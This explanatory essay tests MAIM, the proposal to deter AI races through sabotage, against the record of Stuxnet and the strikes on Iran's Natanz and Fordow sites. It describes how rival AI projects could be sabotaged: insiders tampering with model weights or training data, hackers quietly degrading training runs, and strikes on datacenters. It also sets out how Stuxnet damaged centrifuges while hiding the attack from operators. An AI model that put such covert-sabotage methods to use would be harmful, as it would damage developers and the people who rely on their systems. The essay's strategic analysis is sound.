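# The strikes on Iran's Fordow and Natanz sites as a test of MAIM, the proposal to deter AI races by sabotage

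## What MAIM claims and why Iran is used as a precedent

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed system of deterrence between states that develop artificial intelligence. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) can expect rival states to sabotage its project before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, proposed the idea in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, likens covert sabotage of AI training to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran.

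In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's uranium enrichment plants. That September, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, called the proposal "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts".

Both comparisons are brief, and neither is offered as evidence that MAIM would work. Iran is still the closest thing to a trial that MAIM has had. For about fifteen years, hostile states tried to keep Iran from a technology that Israel considered a threat to its survival, first with covert sabotage and eventually with bombs.

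### The argument step by step

The case for MAIM starts from the fear of what a state could do with sole access to superhuman AI scientists. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such a state could develop and deploy new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them. At worst, it could escape nuclear deterrence altogether. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave the examples of AI that makes the oceans transparent enough to find nuclear submarines and AI that designs a missile defence good enough to blunt an enemy's second strike, meaning its ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. On this view, American promises of good behaviour would not help much, because Russia would not stake its existence on them.

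Rivals also have reason to fear the project's failure, because a developer that loses control of a superintelligence endangers everyone, including its allies. Since a rival loses whether the project succeeds or fails, *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will act before the outcome is known.

MAIM is meant above all to deter an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. In the interview, Hendrycks gave the example of a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly has 100,000 world-class ones, all copies of one AI, working around the clock at a hundred times human speed. A lead of a few months could then grow until no rival could close it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, on most projections, a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence, which leaves rivals time to attack.

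The next step in the argument is that an attack would be fairly easy. Frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters too large and hot to bury easily. Few countries and companies make the best chips, and a powerful state could cut off the supply for months or years. Security at most AI companies is lax. Hendrycks said in the interview that one undisclosed flaw in the workplace messaging program Slack would let a foreign intelligence service read nearly everything at the leading American labs. Better defences are possible, but they take time and money that the project would otherwise spend on research.

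*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes from these premises that a state which expects sabotage will see little point in racing. This is mainly deterrence by denial, which discourages an action by making it likely to fail, rather than deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in return.

A stylised calculation, separate from the authors' own case, shows how much weight denial has to bear. Let V be the value of winning the race, C the cost of trying, p the chance that rivals disable the project, and D any further damage they inflict when they do. Compared with staying out, racing pays only if

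(1 − p)V > C + pD.

If the prize is worth a hundred times the cost of trying and D is zero, racing stops paying only once p passes 99 percent. If D is as large as V, the threshold drops to about 50 percent. Sabotage that works most of the time may therefore fail to deter a state that believes the prize is total dominance, unless the saboteurs also threaten to hurt it in other ways, and such threats are where the danger of war comes in. (The formula also treats a disabled project as gone for good. One that the state can rebuild in a year is a different matter.)

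Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful without stopping every attempt to race. A state that raced despite it would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. They doubt that any state would continue despite such a response.

### The escalation ladder

The paper ranks hostile steps by severity on an escalation ladder. The lowest step is espionage, to learn how far a rival has got, and the next is covert sabotage. Insiders, some of them blackmailed, could tamper with training data, chip factories or a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. Hackers could quietly degrade a training run so that the finished system performs poorly and its builders do not know why. The paper compares covert sabotage to Stuxnet.

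If covert sabotage fails, a state can move to overt cyberattacks on a datacenter's cooling or on the power plants around it. The next step is kinetic strikes, meaning physical attacks on datacenters with weapons such as missiles or bombs. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls these "likely unnecessary", and Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" in the interview two weeks after the paper came out. The most extreme step is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI. The paper uses the term "maiming attacks" for attacks on rival AI projects at any level.

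The escalation ladder is supposed to keep the conflict small. A rival hit by the milder steps learns that worse will follow and has time to negotiate. For the same reason, Hendrycks recommends building datacenters and their power plants away from cities, so that an attacker can cut the power to an AI project without blacking out a city. He takes this from the nuclear planners' idea of city avoidance, under which each side aimed its missiles at military bases.

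Other writers extend the escalation ladder beyond attacks on datacenters. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists what China might do to stop an American project: cyberattacks, deniable physical sabotage, frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and finally high-altitude nuclear detonations to burn out electronics across the continental United States. Delaney thinks the later actions on this list are much less likely than the earlier ones.

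### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, or MAD, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other even after being hit. Hendrycks told his interviewer that he uses the acronym largely for the allusion. He wants it to convey shared vulnerability, which he also sees in power grids and financial systems.

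MAD depends on the threat of retaliation after an attack, and if deterrence works, the retaliation never happens. Under MAIM, by contrast, a rival's research project triggers sabotage before the rival has done anything with its superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja bring in Iran at this point in their essay, as an example of preemption in contrast to nuclear retaliation. They use it to describe the form of the policy and do not judge there whether the attacks on Iran succeeded.

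The attacks on Iran, which had no nuclear weapon, are also better described as preventive than preemptive. Strategists usually call an attack preemptive if it responds to an imminent threat, and preventive if the threat may grow later. Hendrycks and Khoja can call maiming attacks preemptive because they expect states to regard a rival's superintelligence project as an imminent danger. The original paper uses the phrase "preventive sabotage".

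Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM does not require attribution. A nuclear power must know whom to retaliate against, but a state whose training runs keep failing has reason to give up whether or not it knows who is responsible. This seems right as an account of denial. It fits less well with the escalation ladder, because they also want early attacks to signal where the line is, and an anonymous message is a poor basis for negotiation.

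The two regimes also have different goals. MAD has helped prevent nuclear war for most of a century, while MAIM is meant to hold off a destabilising bid for superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on verifiable arrangements.

### A prediction and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes two claims. The descriptive claim is that states will use sabotage to deter AI races, whatever anyone recommends. The normative claim is that governments should therefore make the resulting standoff as stable as they can, because a stable standoff is the safest option available. Delaney separates the two and notes that several responses to the paper had confused them.

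The descriptive claim has not been entirely consistent. The paper's abstract says MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. In the interview, Hendrycks said more cautiously that he was describing where the world might be later, once more decision makers took powerful AI seriously, and not what China was currently discussing.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises, with the United States in the lead for simplicity:

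- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (he gives this about 70 percent).
- If so, China will carry out maiming attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
- If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

These probabilities multiply to about 25 percent. They are one analyst's judgement, but they illustrate how a conclusion can be unlikely even when each step towards it is fairly plausible.

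Hendrycks and his co-authors are well above that. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places them at the high extreme among writers who have assessed how likely preventive conflict over AI is, and places researchers at RAND, the American policy institute, at the low extreme. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) summarises a RAND study in which preventive attack is most likely when a state expects a large shift in power that will leave it exposed to a hostile rival, and thinks force is a cost-effective way to prevent that shift. For AI, the odds would then be highest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting reward for being first.

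Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that either the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, though they think an evident intelligence explosion could change that. The subject seems to be reaching policy circles. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the Washington think tank CNAS recommends that American officials use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how they might intervene to keep China from building roughly human-level AI.

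The normative claim includes proposals for an agreed escalation ladder, talks to clarify which developments would provoke an attack, transparency and inspection, and restraint in fortifying AI projects against sabotage. Someone could accept the prediction and reject these proposals. Delaney points out that the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how one values a future shared with China. Patell and Guest explore a different way to lower the risk of war, in which the United States would find credible ways to show that it will not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss that kind of trust, and discuss it in only one sentence.

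### Iran's enrichment plants

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and weapons designers generally want about 90 percent.

Uranium is usually enriched in gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas at very high speed. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre a little richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge adds very little enrichment, so engineers link many into cascades, with each machine passing its product to the next.

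In 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, a level at which most of the work of reaching weapons grade, about 90 percent, is already done. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Enrichment lowers that ratio to 24 at 4 percent, about 0.7 at 60 percent and about 0.1 at 90 percent. A plant that has reached 60 percent has therefore removed more than 99 percent of the unwanted atoms. Iran would still have had to turn the material into metal and build a working device. It denied wanting a weapon, and most analysts called it a threshold state, meaning that it had no weapon but could build one soon after deciding to.

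Natanz, in central Iran, was the main enrichment site. Iran designed its halls for about 50,000 centrifuges and covered them with concrete and earth. Fordow, near the city of Qom, had room for only about 3,000. It lay almost 300 feet beneath a mountain, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States launch a kinetic strike against Iran* (2025). After the United States, Britain and France exposed the site in 2009, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, that it wanted a reserve plant that could keep enriching if someone attacked Natanz.

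Israeli aircraft struck Natanz, but not Fordow, on the first day of the June 2025 campaign. On the night of 21 June, seven American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bunker-busting bombs on the two sites in about 25 minutes, according to RUSI, a British defence institute. A submarine also fired cruise missiles at a third nuclear site, at Isfahan.

### What the Iranian case can test

Explicit comparisons between MAIM and Iran are rare, and the clearest come from Hendrycks and his co-authors. Others discuss the theory or the strikes without connecting them. Rendall and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent for running nuclear risks over a rival's advance. Within two days of the bombing, Pethokoukis (2025) argued in *Strike on Iran shows why US doesn't want to lose* that Iran's helplessness against stealth aircraft and AI-assisted targeting showed what happens to countries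 that fall behind in technology. That lesson is nearly the opposite of MAIM's, because it gives governments that accept it a reason to race harder on AI.

MAIM depends on three things that can be tested against the Iranian record. The first is whether disabling attacks work, and for how long, given that a state can rebuild from the people, material and knowledge that survive. The second is whether the threat of attack holds a state back beforehand or mostly leads it to hide its work and move it underground. The third is whether both sides stay on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder once attacks begin.

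## How far sabotage and bombing set back enrichment

The attacks on Iran's enrichment programme ranged from malware to 30,000-pound bombs, and each did more physical damage than the last. Iran lost thousands of centrifuges and eventually its main enrichment plants, but there is no public evidence that any attack destroyed much of the uranium it had already enriched.

### Stuxnet

Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged writing it. The control systems at Natanz were not connected to the internet, so the malware had to get in on something like a USB stick, possibly carried by an employee who didn't know it was infected.

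Frequency converters set the speed of a centrifuge's motor, and Stuxnet sent them false commands. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) outlines the attack, drawing on an analysis of the code by the security company Symantec. For 15 minutes, the malware pushed the centrifuges from their normal speed of up to 1,064 revolutions per second towards 1,410. At that speed the rotor wall moves at 443 metres a second, about the most its aluminium can withstand. Stuxnet then waited 27 days, slowed the machines for 50 minutes, returned them to normal speed, and waited another 27 days before repeating the cycle. During each attack it switched off the warnings that would have alerted the operators.

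An earlier version of Stuxnet closed valves instead of changing the centrifuges' speed. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), it was apparently active by late 2007. It secretly closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant and took over the monitoring system, so that the operators saw nothing wrong. The Institute, a Washington think tank that tracks nuclear programmes, suggested that attacking only a third of the cascades could have damaged many machines without making anyone suspicious. Centrifuges at Natanz often broke anyway, and officials close to the IAEA put the failure rate of the IR-1, Iran's first-generation model, at up to 10 percent a year.

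The evidence of damage comes mainly from IAEA inspections. In November 2009 Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed. By the end of January 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section, a total of 1,804 machines. Albright and colleagues estimated that about 1,000 had broken and that Iran had replaced them. In August, six of that section's cascades were still idle.

They were not certain that Stuxnet broke the centrifuges, because they could not confirm that Natanz used the two makes of frequency converter it targeted. Bad manufacturing could also have broken a large batch of centrifuges, although it would not explain why the machines ran for so long first.

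### The dispute over Stuxnet's effect

Iran's output of enriched uranium rose while its centrifuges were breaking, which weakens the case that Stuxnet was a great success. Albright and Walrond (2010), in *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program*, found that production of low-enriched uranium rose from 86 kg to 117 kg a month between late November 2009 and the end of January 2010, with one fewer cascade operating. By 2011 it was about 150 kg a month. An analysis from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2011) put output in the second half of 2010 about 65 percent above the 2009 level and found no trace of the attack in the production figures.

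Barzashka (2013) argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that Stuxnet may have helped Iran. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of her case, *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, the attack made Iran protect its plants more carefully, while the rest of the world believed the programme had suffered a major setback and left it to progress quietly. By contrast, the security company Kaspersky Lab had suggested that Stuxnet might have set Iran back five years or more.

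In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, Lindsay (2013) used Stuxnet to dispute the idea that cyberattacks let weak states threaten strong ones. He argued that turning code into a working weapon is complicated enough to make attack harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally think. The Cato Institute quotes him as saying that "at best" Stuxnet produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself".

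Much of the disagreement is about the baseline. Barzashka compares Iran's output with its earlier output, but allows that it might have grown faster without Stuxnet. The case for a real setback rests on that lost growth. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) shows the number of centrifuges enriching uranium reaching 5,000 in the spring of 2009, falling below 4,000 around the turn of the year, and reaching about 6,000 only in late 2010 or early 2011. By those figures, expansion stalled for about a year and a half, probably in part because of Stuxnet.

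Stuxnet's effect on efficiency is harder to interpret. Working centrifuges produced more on average just after the attack than before it, but their average output fell again in 2011. Albright and Walrond suggest the machines that kept running had always been the better ones, so the average dropped when Iran brought the affected cascades back into service. They also think Stuxnet may have shortened the lives of centrifuges it did not break.

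The loss of 1,000 machines may also have mattered more than it seems, because Iran was short of parts. The Institute estimated, in a passage quoted by the Iran Times, that Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s. It had already installed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to ordinary breakage. That left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more, so Stuxnet may have used up a fifth to a half of the reserve.

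Even so, the Institute concluded in 2011 that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of low-enriched uranium, according to extracts in flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*. It agreed with the sceptics about the build-up. The attackers also seem to have thought the job unfinished, since they infected Iranian organisations again in March, April and May 2010, shortly before researchers found the malware. Iran had largely recovered by the end of 2011, according to Albright and Stricker's *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011*.

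Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. It shrank drastically only after the 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and other powers, when Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia.

### The explosion of 2020 and the blackout of 2021

In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Iran had kept the building shut under the 2015 nuclear deal and opened it after the United States withdrew in 2018. It could have assembled several thousand machines a year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2020), and was probably Iran's only site for doing so on that scale. Fassihi, Pérez-Peña and Bergman (2020) reported in *Iran Admits Serious Damage to Natanz Nuclear Site, Setting Back Program* that Iranian officials conceded a delay of months.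 Albright, Burkhard and Pabian used satellite images to argue in *3/4 of Natanz Centrifuge Assembly Hall Destroyed* that the damage was probably irreparable and would hold back mass deployment of advanced centrifuges "for years to come".

Nine months later, Iran had up to 1,044 centrifuges of one advanced model and 348 of another in the underground hall at Natanz, according to *Iran Adds Machines at Enrichment Plant Struck by Blast* (Murphy, 2021). Iran had put about a thousand advanced centrifuges into storage under the 2015 deal and could reinstall them without an assembly hall, so this does not quite refute the longer estimate. It does show that losing a factory has little immediate effect on a state with spare machines.

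The next attack targeted the centrifuges themselves. On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut both the main and the backup power to the underground hall. Iran blamed Israel, which declined to comment. Power is easy to restore, as Albright told The Intercept (2021), but a sudden blackout destroys some centrifuges, which need power to slow down safely. The Institute for Science and International Security (2021) found significant damage to about half of the cascades that had been enriching. Hot Air's *Iran nuclear-fuel production plummets after Natanz explosion* (2021) cites the IAEA's estimate that output fell from 525 kg of enriched uranium to 273 kg in the three months to 22 May. According to Lappin's *Natanz Blast 'Likely Took 5,000 Centrifuges Offline,' Though its Progression is Troublesome* (2021), the Jewish Institute for the National Security of America estimated a setback of almost two months,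 with about 5,000 IR-1s offline.

Iran responded within days by announcing that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, three times its previous maximum, and a senior diplomat promised to replace the damaged centrifuges and add 1,000 better ones, according to Crisis Group. Iran began producing the 60 percent uranium on 17 April, six days after the blackout, in a separate pilot plant at Natanz. Its envoy to the IAEA had said that two cascades would be enough.

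The blackout halved Iran's output of enriched uranium but did not stop it from enriching to 60 percent, the step that brought it closest to a bomb. The Institute for Science and International Security (2021) reported that Iran had made about 10 kg of 60 percent uranium by 30 August, and considered roughly 40 kg enough for one weapon. The two-month setback in total enrichment capacity was a real loss, but it is a poor measure of how far Iran was from a weapon, because the last stages of enrichment need so few centrifuges.

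### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025. At Natanz it destroyed the above-ground pilot plant and the electricity supply, including the emergency generators. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the loss of power had probably wrecked many of the roughly 15,000 centrifuges underground, much as the blackout had in 2021. The agency later found signs that bombs had also hit the underground halls.

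The American attack on the night of 21 June mattered largely because Fordow was too deep for Israel's weapons. American bombers dropped 12 bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz. General Dan Caine, the senior American military officer, said in remarks quoted by RUSI that a second group of bombers flew west over the Pacific as a decoy and that Iran's fighters never took off. Cruise missiles from a submarine hit the complex at Isfahan, where American officials reportedly considered the tunnels too deep even for bunker-busters.

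Estimates of the damage began to diverge within days:

- A preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked on 24 June, put the setback at a few months. The agency had low confidence in it.
- The Institute for Science and International Security judged the same day, largely from satellite images, that the attacks had effectively destroyed Iran's enrichment programme. It added that stocks of enriched uranium and uninstalled centrifuges remained.
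- At the end of June Grossi called the damage severe but not total, and said that Iran could have some cascades enriching again within months.
- On 2 July the Pentagon gave a figure of one to two years, probably closer to two.

The officials had a stake in the answer, because President Trump had declared the sites "obliterated" on the night of the attack and the leak embarrassed the administration. The estimates also measure different things. Grossi was estimating the time Iran needed to run a few cascades, while the Pentagon was assessing the programme as a whole. Both could be right, since Iran might need years to rebuild two industrial plants but only months to set up a small one somewhere else.

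Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify how far the strikes set back enrichment. Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported that, a year after the strikes, the IAEA could not say whether Iran had suspended all its enrichment work. The effect of those strikes will also be hard to isolate later, because a second, larger war began in late February 2026. Early in that war, the IAEA confirmed from satellite images new damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz but detected no further damage to the underground plant. If Iran has not rebuilt, the reason could be the original damage, the later bombing or a decision to wait.

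### What survived: material, knowledge and secrecy

The IAEA's last figure for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent is 440.9 kg, as of the eve of the strikes. Grossi told the Associated Press that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further and chose to build them. Four years earlier, after the blackout, the stock had been 10 kg.

Iran's highly enriched uranium is easy to move. Iran stores it as a solid in cylinders about the size of a diver's air tank, and the whole stock would fit in a few trucks. In March 2026 Grossi said the IAEA believed that a significant amount was in the tunnels at Isfahan. The agency inferred this from satellite images and what inspectors knew before the war. Some of the rest may lie under rubble at Fordow or Natanz, and Iran may have moved some.

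The strikes also left open whether Iran has another enrichment plant. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new one at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. According to a confidential IAEA report of 13 November 2026, described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material. Diplomats believed it was in the bombed tunnel network. Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. In early June 2026 it let them visit the Bushehr power station, but that runs on Russian fuel and has little to do with Iran's enrichment.

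Before the strikes, inspectors regularly visited Natanz and Fordow. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium. After the bombing, Iran kept inspectors out, so its opponents lost their best source of information about what they were trying to destroy. That was Iran's decision, but an attacker has to count it as a likely consequence of attacking.

Iran had stopped the IAEA from monitoring its centrifuge workshops years before the war, and the agency had already said that it no longer knew how many centrifuges or centrifuge parts Iran had.

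The loss of knowledge is the hardest to estimate. Israel's ambassador to France said in June 2025 that Israel had killed at least 14 nuclear scientists and engineers, and expected this to delay any weapon by years. Some of them probably had rare experience of weapons design, but more people knew how to run centrifuges. Iran had been enriching uranium for nearly two decades, and Natanz alone had needed a large workforce to build, repair and replace its machines. Killing senior scientists could plausibly delay the design of a warhead far more than the rebuilding of a centrifuge cascade.

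### Why the plants and the uranium give different verdicts

The survival of the stockpile matters so much because of the work it takes to enrich uranium, which engineers measure in separative work units (SWU). In early 2010 Natanz had 3,772 centrifuges enriching, which supplied about 3,400 SWU a year. Albright and Walrond calculated that these centrifuges could turn natural uranium into about 22 kg of weapons-grade uranium in a year, a little less than the 25 kg that analysts commonly allow for one bomb.

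If Iran starts from 60 percent, making 25 kg of 90 percent uranium takes about 44 kg of feed and only 56 SWU by the standard formula, assuming the leftover material is still 20 percent uranium-235. A single cascade of 164 of the same IR-1 centrifuges, at about 0.9 SWU each per year, could do this in under five months. The work would fit in a few rooms, whereas in the earlier case it would have taken the whole of Natanz more than a year. Iran's newer centrifuges are several times as productive, so they would need less time or less space.

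This idealised calculation leaves out breakdowns, the time needed to set up the cascade and the later work of making uranium metal. The June 2025 strikes hit the facility Iran was building at Isfahan for that last step. Iran would also have to hide all this work from foreign intelligence services, after a war in which Israel had shown how well it knew the programme.

By almost any estimate, the June 2025 strikes stopped Iran from enriching uranium on an industrial scale, and they set back enrichment far more than the earlier sabotage had. Reuters describes the known plants as destroyed or badly damaged. Whether the strikes also took away Iran's option of building a bomb depends on where the 440.9 kg of enriched uranium is, whether Iran can reach it and whether Iran has at least one working cascade. The IAEA cannot answer any of these questions, and it called its lack of information about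 the uranium "a matter of serious proliferation concern".

Estimates like the Pentagon's two-year setback are hard to apply to MAIM, because the time it takes to rebuild a plant is only an upper limit on how long a rival is safe, and that limit applies only if the state needs to rebuild the plant.

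## Whether the threat deterred Iran and how far the attacks escalated

Iran faced the threat of attack for more than two decades before Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants. In that time it never built a nuclear weapon, but it came within weeks of having the material for one.

### The halt of 2003

Iran ran a secret nuclear weapons programme until 2003. In *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), Brewer attributes Iran's decision to stop to international pressure and the risk of a military attack. An Iranian opposition group had exposed Natanz in 2002, and in March 2003 the United States invaded neighbouring Iraq, saying it had to remove weapons of mass destruction.

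This episode gives the strongest support to the idea that the threat of attack held Iran back, but several other things happened at about the same time. The invasion removed Saddam Hussein, who had fought Iran for eight years and was probably one of its main reasons for wanting a bomb. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted mainly in response to international scrutiny after its secret work was exposed. Fear of attack probably contributed, but nobody outside the Iranian leadership knows how much.

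The halt also covered only Iran's dedicated weapons programme. Iran afterwards concentrated on enrichment, which it could describe as civilian. Brewer calls this hedging, which means deliberately building up the capacity to make a weapon while putting off the decision to make one. By October 2023 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for its first bomb within weeks.

A threat can deter a state from building a bomb without stopping it from becoming a threshold state. Suppose a state's enemies will attack if they catch it building a weapon, and they need three months to notice and strike. If building the weapon would take a year, the state will probably fail, so it has good reason not to start. But if it first spends a decade on enrichment that its enemies tolerate, and so cuts the final stage to two months, it might succeed. The threat therefore gives the state a reason to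 shorten the final stage before starting it. (In the stylised calculation given earlier, preparation lowers p, the chance that rivals disable the project in time.) The enemies' obvious response is to attack the preparation itself, which is roughly what Israel did in June 2025.

Iran never tried the last step to a weapon. Brewer thinks one important reason was that its leaders doubted they could finish one before Israel and the United States found out and intervened. This is deterrence by denial, and it is the part of the record most favourable to MAIM. But it depended on very good intelligence about Iran, and Brewer warns that such intelligence may not be available in future cases.

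### Iran's own attempt to deter

Iran tried to turn its threshold status into a deterrent of its own. A state that is close to a bomb can threaten to build one if anybody attacks it. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, whose theory Brewer tests, calls this "deterrence by proliferation" and sets three conditions for a threshold state to deter its enemies:

- It can produce fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium.
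- It has a great deal at stake in the dispute.
- Its programme is not unambiguously meant to produce weapons.

The last condition matters because the threat cannot deter an enemy that believes the bomb will be built anyway. Brewer concludes that Iran arguably met all three conditions between 2023 and 2025, but Israel still attacked it.

Iran relied for its defence on its nuclear programme, its missiles and allied armed groups abroad, such as Hezbollah in Lebanon. This combination seemed to work for a few months after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and the war in Gaza began. Militias backed by Iran had attacked American forces more than 170 times by early February 2024, and for most of that period the United States responded only with limited strikes. It also talked its European partners out of censuring Iran at the IAEA in November 2023 and March 2024, because it feared Iran would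 respond by expanding enrichment. In January 2024 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said in a television interview that Iran had already achieved deterrence without a nuclear weapon.

The test began on 1 April, when Israel bombed the Iranian consulate in Syria. On 13 April Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel, its first direct attack on the country. While Iran waited for Israel to respond, the officer in charge of protecting Iran's nuclear sites warned that Iran might rethink its nuclear doctrine if Israel threatened the sites. Iranian officials had never before threatened so openly to build a bomb. Israel then destroyed some air-defence equipment near a nuclear site and did nothing more, so the officials may well have thought the threat had worked.

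In September 2024 Israel killed Hezbollah's leadership and destroyed about two-thirds of the group's rockets and missiles. Iran fired around 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October but did little damage. On 26 October Israel destroyed Iran's best air defences and twelve of the mixers Iran used to make solid missile fuel. These losses left Iran more dependent on its nuclear option and less able to protect it.

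Brewer notes that Iran had more reason to fear an attack on its enrichment plants in October than in April, but its officials had mostly stopped threatening to build a bomb, and Eslami stressed how long it would take even to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brewer infers that Iran's leaders had come to believe such threats could provoke an attack. Iran had also elected a more moderate president between April and October, which probably explains some of the change in tone.

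The secret work increased as the public threats faded. From about March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence saw signs that Iranian scientists were doing computer modelling, explosives work and metallurgy useful for a weapon. In late 2024 or early 2025, Iran reportedly began exploring a crude device that it could build quickly. American officials did not think it had decided to build one. Brewer considers this work a key factor in Israel's decision to attack, so steps Iran took to feel safer helped cause the war.

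The threat may still have had some effect in October 2024, since Israel did not bomb the enrichment plants then. Brewer thinks American opposition is a better explanation. Israel attacked the plants eight months later, when the United States had a president who was willing to allow it. By then Israel could also be fairly confident that its intelligence services would notice if Iran tried to build a weapon, and that its bombs would arrive before Iran finished.

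The study infers what Iranian leaders thought from their public statements, their actions and conversations with foreign officials, so its account of their motives is less certain than its account of events. It is also debatable whether Iran met the third condition. Brewer concedes that when a programme is this advanced, ambiguity about intentions may make no practical difference to the enemy. In that case, Fuhrmann's theory could still hold, but it would give little reassurance to a threshold state, which cannot control how its enemies interpret its programme.

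As the danger grew, Iran became more cautious in public and pursued diplomacy, but it also did more of the work that its enemies most wanted to stop, which is awkward for MAIM.

### Retaliation in June 2025

Iran began firing missiles at Israel on 13 June 2025, the first day of the Israeli campaign. By Israeli counts, Iran launched about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones during the twelve-day war. These attacks killed 28 people in Israel. Israeli strikes killed 1,060 people in Iran according to an Iranian government foundation, and 1,190 according to a US-based human rights group, which identified 436 of them as civilians.

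Iran treated the United States much more carefully, responding to its attack without giving it much reason to hit back. On 23 June, two days after the American bombing, Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East. It gave warning beforehand, and nobody died. Iran also pointed out that the number of missiles matched the number of bunker-busting bombs the Americans had dropped. President Trump thanked Iran for the notice and announced a ceasefire the same day.

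Israel's campaign was less restrained. In the first hours of the war, Israel killed many of Iran's most senior military commanders, and its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called on Iranians to stand up to their government. Iran still left the Strait of Hormuz open. A large share of the world's oil passes through the strait, and closing it was the most damaging thing Iran could have done.

### The war that began in February 2026

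The ceasefire held, but the dispute over enrichment continued. In late August 2025 Britain, France and Germany started the procedure to restore the UN sanctions that the 2015 nuclear deal had lifted. They had offered to wait if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The sanctions returned in late September. Iran's currency collapsed in December, protests spread, and in January 2026 security forces killed thousands of protesters.

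The United States then assembled its largest force in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while negotiating with Iran about its nuclear programme. On 28 February, with the talks still under way, American and Israeli aircraft and missiles struck targets across Iran and killed Khamenei and several other leaders. Trump said the purpose was to change the regime.

Iran showed less restraint this time, attacking Israel, American bases and the Gulf states that hosted them. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which caused the largest disruption to oil supplies on record. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain attacked Iran in return. Fighting also resumed between Israel and Hezbollah, and Israel occupied part of southern Lebanon.

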